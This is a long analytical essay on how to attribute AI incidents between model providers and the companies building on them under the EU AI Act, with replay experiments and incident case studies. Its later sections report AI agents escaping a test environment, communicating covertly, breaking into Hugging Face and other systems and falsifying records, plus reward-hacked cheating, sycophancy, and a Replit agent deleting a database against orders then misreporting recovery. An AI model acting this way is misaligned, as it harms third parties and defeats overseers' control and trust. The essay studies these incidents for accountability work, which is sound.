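In the first version, Company S can truthfully say that another model would have avoided the low rating, and Company M can truthfully say that it had warned its customers. In the second version, the stated limits don't help, because they don't cover an ordinary bug in Company S's software.

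Documentation is also a weak basis for blame because Company M writes it. Company M could add "not for medical use" and shift the blame for every medical incident to its customers without making any patient safer. Comparing models avoids this problem, but it requires an experiment.

The companies may also disagree about which parts belong to the model. If Company S had fine-tuned Company M's model, they could argue over whether an investigator who replaces "the model" should also remove the extra training. Sun and colleagues describe a similar dispute over Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. When regulators argued that its system violated privacy rights, the company replied that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of faces.

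### The investigation step by step

Everyone involved should preserve their records before anyone fixes anything. For the triage assistant, those records are the evidence described earlier, such as the exact request and the results of any tool calls, plus the version of Company S's software. Sidhu and colleagues add organisational records, such as design changes after release and who approved them. These can show both that the software cut a record and why.

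Investigators then replay the case under the same conditions. If Company M still offers the same model version, Company S can send it the saved request many times. Company S should use the saved results of tool calls, because the hospital's live record now contains information the assistant didn't have at the time.

Even an exact copy of the saved data may not reproduce the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed script instead of an AI model, so a model couldn't cause any differences. The restored copies still diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at a 5% tool-failure rate, and in 20 at a 20% rate.

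The copies had matched one another every time, so comparing only the copies would have missed the problem. The saved data lacked the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that position, every copy matched the original run. The differences never changed the final result in this experiment, but they could matter more when a model reacts to each failed tool call. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that exact replay may be impossible for models that another company hosts. Company S would then have to repeat the case many times and compare failure rates.

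The next step is to replace the model and keep everything else the same. Company S can do this with any competing model it can buy. But Company S probably wrote its instructions to suit Company M's model, so another model might do worse with them for reasons unrelated to its medical ability.

Company S also needs a control, because a failure can disappear when nobody has fixed anything. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restored each of a set of failed AI agent runs to a random earlier step and let the agent continue without any correction. The agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. If Company S tried a new model once and got a correct rating, the old model might also have given one on a second attempt.

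Company S should also keep the original model and correct or remove parts of the system one at a time. It could send the full patient record instead of the shortened one, simplify its instructions or turn off a tool. Company M could edit the text of a saved request and run it again, but it couldn't test how the assistant retrieves records or turns an answer into an urgency level.

Finally, investigators check whether other customers' products that use the model fail in the same way. If ten products with different software all underrate the same symptoms, the model is probably part of the cause. If only Company S's product does, the fault may be in its software or in how that software works with the model.

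| Step | Who can run it | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the records | The hospital, Company S and Company M, each for its own records | Routine deletion, or a fix that comes too early |
| Replay the case on the same model version | Company S, or Company M if it has the full request and the tool results | Company M has withdrawn the version or changed the software that runs it |
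| Replace the model | Company S | Company S wrote its instructions for the original model |
| Correct or remove parts of the system | Company S; Company M only for text inside the request | Company S doesn't suspect the faulty part |
| Look for the failure at other customers | Company M or a cloud platform; Company S only among its own hospitals | Customers haven't noticed the failure or don't report it |

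This supports the second claim for the cut-off more than the distribution of the records does. Company S can run three of the five steps almost without help if it has good logs and the original model version is still available. Company M needs Company S's software to run the same comparisons. But Company S depends on Company M to keep that version available and to look for the failure elsewhere.

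### How many replays are enough

A model can give different answers to the same request, so a few successful replays prove little. If a failure has probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that number must be no more than 0.05, which gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln (1 − *p*).

Company S needs 299 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once if it occurs in 1% of runs (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1). It needs 36 if the failure rate is 8%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%.

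Even if Company S sees no failures in 299 replays, it can't rule out the assistant as the cause. If the assistant failed 1% of the time, about one in 20 such series would still show no failures, and the share would be higher if it failed less often. A 0.1% failure rate could still matter to hospitals that use the assistant for a million patients.

Seeing the failure once shows that it can recur, but not what causes it. To find the cause, Company S has to compare failure rates between versions, which can take many more runs. By a standard formula, it needs about 134 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an 8% and a 1% failure rate at the usual 5% significance level. To distinguish 1% from 0.5%, it needs about 4,700 runs of each.

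### A two-by-two test

Suppose Company S tests four versions of the assistant on the patient's case. Each version uses either the original model or a replacement, and either the original or corrected Company S software. The table gives three invented sets of failure rates.

| Version | Pattern A: two faults combine | Pattern B: mostly the model | Pattern C: either fault is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
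| As built | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Another model | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Corrected system | 1% | 7.5% | 8% |
| Both changes | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In Pattern B, the model is fairly clearly the main cause, because switching to another model removes seven of the eight percentage points, while correcting the system removes only half a point.

In pattern A, replacing the model removes seven points, and so does correcting the software, so the two companies could both report accurate results and still disagree about the cause. If Company S replaces only the model, it will conclude that the model was the cause. If Company M persuades Company S to correct only the software, Company M will conclude that the software was.

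In 10,000 runs of each version in pattern A, the assistant would fail about 800 times as built and 100 times with another model. At most 100 of the 800 original failures could also have happened with the other model, so changing the model would have prevented at least 700. Correcting the system would also have prevented at least 700. These two groups must share at least 600 failures, or three quarters of the 800. Either change alone would have prevented those shared failures, so there is no single answer to whether the model or the system caused them.

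The percentages can also be split into four parts. Half a percentage point remains after replacing the model and correcting the system. Using the original model in the corrected system adds half a point, and so does using the replacement model in the original system. The remaining 6.5 points appear only when the original model and the original system are used together.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, can still divide the blame. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses them to share credit among interacting steps in an agent's run. The method averages the effect of each change over every possible order of the changes. In pattern A, replacing the model removes seven points if it comes first and half a point if it comes second, an average of 3.75. Correcting the system gets the same score, so each company receives half the blame. This might be a fair way to split costs, but it adds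 no information beyond the four failure rates.

Who can make a fix and whom it would protect matter more for preventing further deaths. Company S can probably correct its software sooner, which would protect patients at its own hospitals. A better model from Company M could also protect patients who depend on other companies' products.

Pattern C could mislead investigators who make only one change at a time. Because neither change has an effect on its own, they might clear both companies. They would find the cause only by making both changes together.

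### Finding causes by reading the record

Many researchers study the related problem of finding what caused a failure in a system of several AI agents. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs. Experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. When AI models read the records of these runs, the best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time.

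Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed a list of 14 kinds of failure from 150 runs and applied it to more than 1,600 runs from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. The list includes faults in the system's design, poor coordination between agents and weak checking of results. The people who classified the failures agreed closely, with a score of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

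Agreement on what went wrong doesn't prove that it caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody can tell from the record of a finished run whether a problem caused the failure or merely happened alongside it. They point out that Cemri and colleagues often found that successful runs had checking failures too. Cemri and colleagues did test some changes to system design, which brought improvements of 9.4% and 15.6%. Those tests show that better design helps, but a better model might have prevented some of the same failures.

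Experts agree much less about where a failure began. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave three experts the same 289 records and asked them to mark every step that contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. For example, one expert might blame an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another might consider that reasonable.

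In and colleagues conclude that many failures have no single correct explanation. They also argue that earlier benchmarks made AI models look worse than they were by accepting only one answer. They ran each model several times and ranked the steps by how often the model blamed them. These rankings were much closer to the experts' combined ranking than random guesses were. But disagreement among three experts is weak evidence that a failure had several causes. The records may have been unclear, or some of the experts may have been wrong, and none of them tested their explanations by rerunning the task.

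Even so, some tools require a single answer. *Co-Harness* (2026), for example, automatically improves the software around a model. It asks an AI model to read a failed run and choose one of six root causes. Five concern the prompt, tools, skills, connecting software or memory, and the sixth is "agent error". An investigator who used this list on pattern A would have to choose either the model or the system. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) takes a better approach and allows several labels for each failure, because causes can interact.

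### Finding causes by changing something

Researchers can be more certain of a failure's cause if they create it themselves. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replayed the beginning of successful runs and then inserted one error into each. They kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. According to *ReCast* (2026), the errors fall into 18 types, including mistakes in perception, planning and coordination. These failures are useful for testing an investigator, but they can't show how often real failures have a single cause, because the researchers gave every failure exactly one.

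Canale and Soulis instead used mistakes that agents had made on their own. The agents worked in a simulated back office for an online shop, where they issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. Thirteen AI models each read 62 failed runs, chose one step in each and proposed a replacement action. For each proposal, the researchers restored the run to that step, made the change and let the original agent finish the task five times. They measured the effect as the success rate with the change minus the success rate of a control that repeated the agent's original action at the same step.

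The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control. The differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably, and there were five failures that no model could repair. These results are much stronger than early work on Who&When might have suggested, although the tasks and scoring differ.

In one example, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries but failed to send a complete email. Nine models replaced the faulty email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts. Two others had the agent look up an order at step 34 instead, and it succeeded in three of five. The controls succeeded at most once. Two different changes could therefore repair the same failure, much as in pattern A.

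A successful repair doesn't necessarily identify the original mistake. If the triage assistant had asked the nurse to check the low rating, the patient might have survived, but its failure to ask may not be why the rating was low. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this, and their scores don't depend on finding the earliest cause.

They also show why investigators shouldn't rely on one model's diagnosis of a death. When they ran GPT-6 Luna twice on the same 62 failures, it chose the same step only 74% of the time, even though its average score changed little.

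### How closely the experiments resemble real incidents

These experiments are easier than a real investigation because Canale and Soulis had complete records, exact copies of the simulated office and a program that could check every refund to the cent. Someone investigating the patient's death might have to combine records from three organisations, and doctors might disagree about the correct urgency level.

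The failures are also unusually consistent, because Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task and rarely succeeded when they restarted the run. Their method would almost never select a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, even though such a failure could harm many patients.

Most of the experiments also don't directly test whether the model or the system was at fault. Their aim is to find the agent or step responsible, but an agent consists of a model and instructions, and several agents can use the same model. If investigators find that the "symptom-checking agent" made the decisive mistake, they still don't know whether Company M's model or Company S's instructions caused it.

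One of Canale and Soulis's smaller tests comes closer to separating the model's effect from the system's. They had collected 21 consistent failures from an agent using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 20 late-delivery tasks. They then gave 70 such tasks, including those 20, to an agent using Qwen 3.8 Flash, which produced no failures consistent enough to use in 210 first attempts. Replacing the model removed nearly all of the consistent failures, but the researchers didn't test whether a better system would have done the same for the original model. Cemri and colleagues did the other half of the comparison by changing the system, but they used different tasks, so nobody can combine the two studies' results into a two-by-two test.

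Still, some of the difficulties in the experiments will also occur in real incidents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail without an error message, and that an early bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later. For example, the triage assistant might retrieve the wrong record at the start and then process it correctly.

### Harm without a single cause

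The European Commission's draft guidance on reporting serious incidents may be too simple for such cases. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises it for assuming that an incident involves one system and one event, as well as a single cause. The paper gives the example of German fuel prices, which rose when pricing algorithms reacted to one another without any explicit agreement between the sellers. In the 2010 "Flash Crash", automated trading systems reacted to each other and cut market value by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes.

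The criticism is only partly fair, because investigators can find more than one cause with the draft's test of whether the harm would probably have happened without the system. If they applied the test separately to the model and to the rest of the system in pattern A, they would identify both as causes.

The test fails in cases like pattern C. Suppose the triage assistant gives the patient too low a rating and another company's bed-allocation system independently sends the patient to the back of the queue. If either mistake alone would have caused the fatal delay, correcting only one would not have saved the patient, so the test would clear both companies. Fuel prices could raise a similar problem, since they might stay high if only one seller replaced its algorithm.

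A reporting form could at least allow for several causes. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's template covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves firm conclusions for the final report. On the form from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), companies report whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and they can describe failures in the data, the model and the system. Company S could use the OECD's form to report the result of a two-by-two test without naming a single cause.

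Gradual harm is harder to report because there may be no particular event to investigate. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of reporting criteria on ten incidents. When harm built up over many interactions, they couldn't tell whether the harm would have happened without any one interaction. One case was the wave of sexualised deepfakes that people made with the chatbot Grok, which produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. An assessor might rate a single image as moderately harmful, but millions of them as severe.

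The same thing could happen in triage. Suppose nurses working alone would give 1% of patients too low a rating, and the assistant raises that to 1.2%. Among 100,000 patients, 1,200 would get too low a rating instead of 1,000. If the assistant only adds errors and prevents none, it is responsible for 200 of the 1,200. For any one of these patients, there is a one in six chance that the assistant caused the low rating, so investigators couldn't conclude that it probably did. If they investigated all 1,200 cases one at a time, they could miss all 200 errors that the assistant caused.

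Gomez and colleagues point to an EU law on digital resilience in finance that requires companies to group related incidents with the same root cause. Such a rule would help if investigators already knew the cause, but they may need to group the incidents before they can find it.

For continuing harm, Gomez and colleagues suggest a different trigger, also from finance, where companies monitor fraud losses and act when the losses exceed an agreed level. In triage, a regulator could require an investigation whenever the share of patients rated too low rose above a set limit. Hospitals would need to review a sample of ratings regularly to measure that share, but an investigation could begin without anyone connecting the assistant to a particular death.

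## What incidents from 2025 and 2026 show about finding the cause

A company that makes both the model and the product has all the records in one place and no other company to blame. In four well-documented cases, such companies still took between a few days and seven weeks to explain a fault. Finding the cause can therefore be hard even when Company M and Company S are the same company.

### Faults inside one company

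In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI explained on 12 July that it had changed the software around Grok late on 7 July and noticed the offensive posts the next morning. Its engineers experimented with Grok's standing instructions and traced the behaviour to a few lines, including one that told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI concluded that the cause was independent of the underlying model.

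That conclusion goes further than the published evidence. xAI reported only half of the two-by-two test. Its experiments suggest that Grok behaved better without those lines, but they don't show how another model would have behaved with them. If another model would have followed the same instructions without praising Hitler, this was a combined fault like the one in pattern A.

OpenAI had the opposite problem in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, and user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear by 27 April. It first changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then began restoring the previous model on 28 April.

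In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), OpenAI wrote that several changes to the model's training "may have" caused the problem in combination, though each had looked useful separately. One change rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. The model had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with users, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

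A change to the system therefore reduced a problem that came from the model. If Company S had made the same repair, it might have concluded that its own instructions were at fault.

Finding the cause took longer when Claude's answers got worse in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the infrastructure that ran Claude. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong kind of server. After a routine change on 29 August, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic published its explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

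The faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

Whether these were faults in the model is debatable. They weren't in its parameters, so they belonged to the system under Sun and colleagues' definition. But Company S would have experienced them as a worse model, and switching to a competitor's model would have solved the problem. Company S could have proved that the answers had changed, but only Anthropic and the cloud companies that ran Claude could inspect the servers.

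Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Code, its programming agent, in spring 2026. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), it traced users' complaints to three changes in the product:

- On 4 March, it reduced the amount of reasoning the agent did by default.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the agent repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning in some sessions.
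- On 16 April, it added an instruction to write less, which made the agent's code worse.

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't reproduce the problems or distinguish the complaints from normal variation. It had corrected all three changes by 20 April and published its explanation on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change.

This time the API was unaffected. API customers were using the same models without Claude Code's software, so this was evidence that the faults were in that software and not in the models. If another company had owned Claude Code, it could have found these faults in its own list of changes, while Anthropic would have seen only that its other customers were unaffected.

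The second claim for the cut-off holds for Claude Code and probably for Grok, where the decisive records were about the product. It doesn't hold for the flattering update or the server faults, where the decisive records were about the model's training or the machines that ran it. Four cases are too few to estimate how often each kind occurs, but they suggest that the company that made a change is usually best placed to discover that it caused harm.

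### When two companies are involved

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, whose AI agent uses other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, to write and run software. The agent deleted his live database although he had told it to change nothing, then wrongly told him that the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin reported this on X.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said within days that the deletion should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would separate customers' test databases from their live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. These changes would limit the damage from almost any model's mistake, and Replit could make them without help. But they don't explain why the model ignored Lemkin's instruction. Another company using the same model without such protection could have had the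 same accident.

FoloToy sold a talking teddy bear called Kumma that used an OpenAI model. In November 2025, the American consumer group PIRG reported that the bear had told its testers where to find knives and matches and had discussed sexual topics. FoloToy suspended sales and announced a safety audit. OpenAI said it had suspended FoloToy's access for breaking its policies.

OpenAI's statement was about whether FoloToy had followed the limits on using the model, which is only one of the three meanings of "caused by the model". The companies' statements didn't establish whether another model would have refused to answer, or whether FoloToy's instructions had weakened the model's safeguards. OpenAI could stop the immediate danger without knowing this, but other toy companies would need to know it to avoid the same fault.

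### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that its AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion earlier that week (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement and hired outside specialists to help investigate.

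Hugging Face had good evidence of what had happened in its own systems. It had recorded more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, and it used AI to reconstruct them in hours instead of days. But it said it didn't know which model was responsible. The agents might have used a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or a downloaded model with no safeguards.

Other model providers' safeguards also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the records with commercial models, but the safeguards blocked its requests because the records contained real attack material. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. A system provider investigating a cyberattack could face the same problem, even if its model provider wanted to help.

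OpenAI identified its own models as the source. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent in training communicating without permission, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff respond to an outage that agents had caused, without understanding its wider significance |
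| 11 July | Agents first break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flags suspicious activity on the company's own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and the public |

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and the agents left the test environment to look for answers to the test. The company took nine days from the first break-in to discover that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's notice presumably helped, since it gave investigators an incident to match with the activity they had found.

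The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. By then, Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement about an unknown attacker. Earlier contact between the companies might have avoided the need to involve law enforcement, but Hugging Face couldn't have known whom to contact.

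Evidence can also fail to reach the people investigating an incident when one company owns both the model and the system. According to OpenAI, the people who led the response on 5 July didn't know how the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen signs of it weeks earlier.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI took another five weeks to explain publicly why its models had behaved this way. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the intrusion. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated the models' behaviour independently. Hugging Face published a separate 23-page report in July, to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune (2026).

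OpenAI found causes in both the model and the set-up around it. Training had rewarded some forms of cheating, and the rate of cheating rose during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Some of the tasks may have been impossible.

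On the system side, OpenAI had run the test without many of the protections in its public products. In later tests of the same kind, it found that running a model with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions could reduce how often the model tried to compromise computer infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

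The hundredfold fall is strong evidence that the set-up mattered. To find out how much the model mattered, OpenAI would also have to put a different model in the original set-up and compare the rates. Agents using a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did take part in the incident, but OpenAI attributes the main break-in to a research model that it never intended to release. Outsiders can't compare the two models without knowing how many agents used each one and how often they misbehaved.

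According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), Anthropic reviewed its records of more than 141,000 test runs soon after OpenAI's disclosure. It reported on 30 July that Claude models had also escaped a test environment. The models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

These findings are a reason not to limit a model provider's duty to incidents it happens to hear about. Anthropic found the break-ins by searching old records, and the affected organisations might never have been able to identify the model. A full monitoring duty costs more, but it may be the only way to find out about this kind of incident.

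### Did the AI Act require a report?

Both companies told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public, as Commission officials confirmed in Foo's Reuters story, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In their October analysis for LawAI, Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Their argument is reasonable, but there are two obstacles to accepting it.

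The first is the gap in the definition of a serious incident, which may count only physical damage as harm to property and would then exclude stolen data and credentials. No other category seems to fit, because nobody died, Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and there is no public evidence of a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights.

An ordinary reader might well consider the intrusion harm to property. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, describes it that way, but the entry isn't an official OECD view or a legal interpretation.

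Bastians and Herbosch instead rely on the broader reading in the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which they think covers attacks by a model. The Code lists cyberattacks among the systemic risks that providers must address, so it would be strange to require a provider to prevent such an attack but not to report one. OpenAI has signed the Code, which makes it harder for it to reject this reading.

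A breach must also be serious. The two lawyers point out that about 1,200 agents were involved, roughly 700 of them took part in the attack, and some falsified records of what they had done. I think this intrusion would count as serious on almost any test, but these facts don't provide a threshold for smaller ones.

The second obstacle is that the Act generally covers models that a provider has placed on the EU market. OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage. Bastians and Herbosch therefore base their argument on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents broke into Hugging Face. On their reading, Sol's involvement makes the incident reportable, and a useful report would then have to cover the research model too.

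According to OpenAI's own account, Sol agents copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Sol caused that part of the harm, so the argument doesn't depend on treating it as a cause of the whole intrusion. OpenAI could reply that the main break-in would have happened without Sol. If so, Sol didn't cause the break-in under the usual test of whether the harm would have happened anyway. It is less clear whether the copying was serious enough to report by itself.

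The Commission told MLex (2026) that it would assess each incident separately, and that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. That could bring the research model directly under the Act. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear whether a test counts as real-world testing once the model escapes.

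Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case didn't provide enough legal certainty. He has a point, because a provider has only days to decide whether to report. If the Code's five-day deadline began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion, OpenAI informed the Commission in time. But another provider could have spent those five days deciding that the Act didn't apply.

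### Three other incidents

OpenAI's agents were involved in at least three other incidents in 2026. The company's reporting of them doesn't follow an obvious pattern:

| Incident | What happened | Did OpenAI report it to the Commission? |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | Agents flooded a public library of software for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials | No |
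| Australian government health portal, June | A breach of the portal | OpenAI hasn't said |
| German wiki, spring | Agents took over a disused website and used it to exchange messages | Yes, on an undisclosed date |

The German case did the least visible damage. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the agents produced about 18,000 posts in two months but stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks.

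It seems odd that OpenAI reported this incident but not the one at RubyGems, where agents had tried to steal credentials. Bastians and Herbosch suggest that legal uncertainty may partly explain such choices. Publicity may be another reason, since OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident amid press coverage and the Commission could hardly have overlooked it. But the Commission won't say when OpenAI filed the report, so we can't tell whether that was before or after the story became public.

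The date also matters legally, because the Act requires reports without undue delay. It isn't clear which category of serious incident the wiki could belong to. OpenAI may have reported something the Act doesn't cover, which would be to its credit but would be little evidence of how well the reporting duty works.

None of these incidents involved a system provider that could have reported in the model provider's place. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was training or testing its own models, and the victim had no duty under the Act to report. If agents using a model below the cut-off did the same thing, the Act wouldn't require the model provider to report it either.

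### The Commission's questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission could begin enforcing the model rules. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

The lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include incident reporting. Mätzler adds that the office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers. Company S can therefore report a problem with a model to the AI Office even if the model's provider has no duty to do so.

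In October, the AI Office sent separate requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

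The Commission wanted more details in November. Uuk summarises its questions, as a spokesperson described them:

- How many incidents had there been?
- Where had they affected the EU?
- How had the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response?

The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Its first question suggests that incident reporting was not working well, because a good reporting system would already have given the Commission a count of the serious incidents.

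*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That approach would avoid the argument over property, because the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks doesn't depend on the definition of a serious incident. It wouldn't avoid the argument over models that never reached the market. A fine for poor risk assessment would also leave other providers unsure which incidents they have to report.

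### The incidents that are missing

These cases are a poor sample for judging the cut-off because they mostly concern the largest AI companies, whose leading models aren't exempt. OpenAI could hire outside investigators, rerun its tests and delay other research while it looked for causes. A small provider might have neither the staff nor the records to find them. A reporting duty could therefore be more expensive for it than for OpenAI, or its faults could go unexplained more often. We can't tell from the published cases which effect is larger.

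These cases also over-represent faults that many people noticed. Anthropic had complaints from thousands of Claude users, and anyone on X could read Grok's posts. A hospital with one unexpected death has much less evidence. No company in these cases had to determine whether a single bad answer had contributed to a patient's death, so their investigation times are a weak guide to how long Company S would take.

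Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by a European think tank, points out that the public's knowledge of the intrusion depends on what two companies chose to disclose. It contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary flights. METR and Redwood Research provided some of this independent scrutiny, but they needed OpenAI's agreement.

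The Hugging Face incident would have been much harder to trace if the agents had used a downloaded model on computers its provider didn't run. The provider would have had no suspicious activity on its own network to investigate. Hugging Face would still have had its record of 17,000 actions, but perhaps no way to find out whose model had taken them.

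## Passing incident information between companies

The fault behind the patient's death may also exist in other companies' products. Suppose Company T sells software, built on the same model from Company M, that helps ambulance dispatchers judge how urgent a call is. If the model underrates the urgency of heart attacks with unusual symptoms, people calling for an ambulance are at risk too. But the AI Act doesn't clearly require anyone to warn Company T.

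### How a warning can get lost

In this example, the high-risk rules apply and Company M's model is below the systemic-risk cut-off. The hospital tells Company S about the death, and Company S reports it to the market surveillance authority. After some testing, Company S finds that the model keeps misjudging the same symptoms, so it adds an instruction to treat them as urgent. Article 20 of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, requires Company S to correct its assistant if it doesn't comply with the Act and, where applicable, to inform the hospitals that use it. The article doesn't mention the model provider.

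Company S may well tell Company M anyway, because it wants a better model. But it may keep quiet if Company M sells a competing product. If Company M learns of the fault, it can fix it in the next version without telling anyone why. Company T might then keep using the old version for months, because it has no reason to think the update matters for safety.

The authorities could notice the connection, since the national authority must notify the Commission of the death. But Company S may file its first report before testing the model, so the report may not list the model as a possible cause. Article 73 also doesn't require anyone to warn Company T.

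| From | To | Duty under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Company S | Must inform it immediately of a serious incident |
| Company S | Its other hospitals | Must inform them, where applicable, if the assistant doesn't comply with the Act |
| Company S | Company M | None |
| Company M | Company S | Must give the help set out in their written agreement |
| Company M | Company T | No specific duty to warn, unless their own agreement includes one |
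| Company S | Company T | None |

### What a written agreement can cover

The written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between Company S and Company M is most likely to fill these gaps. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, concludes that a supplier has to help investigate a serious incident only as far as Article 25(4) covers it.

Schnurr suggests that an agreement could require suppliers to answer questions when a customer suspects a serious incident, pass on corrections and recall decisions, and share news of incidents in other products that use the same input. The last of these would protect Company T. He distinguishes between "pull", where the customer asks, and "push", where the supplier volunteers information. Company S can pull because it knows about the death, but Company T needs a push because it can't ask about a fault it has never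 heard of.

In the agreement, Company M could also promise to preserve a particular exchange as soon as Company S asks, before Company M's usual retention period ends. The Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but it sets no such period for a model provider's logs.

Company M wouldn't have to answer every question. On Schnurr's reading, a request must be necessary for a specific duty that Company S has under the Act. He also suggests that a supplier should answer more questions the more its input affects the system's risks. Company S could then expect far more answers from Company M, whose model makes the medical judgement, than from the company that supplies its fonts.

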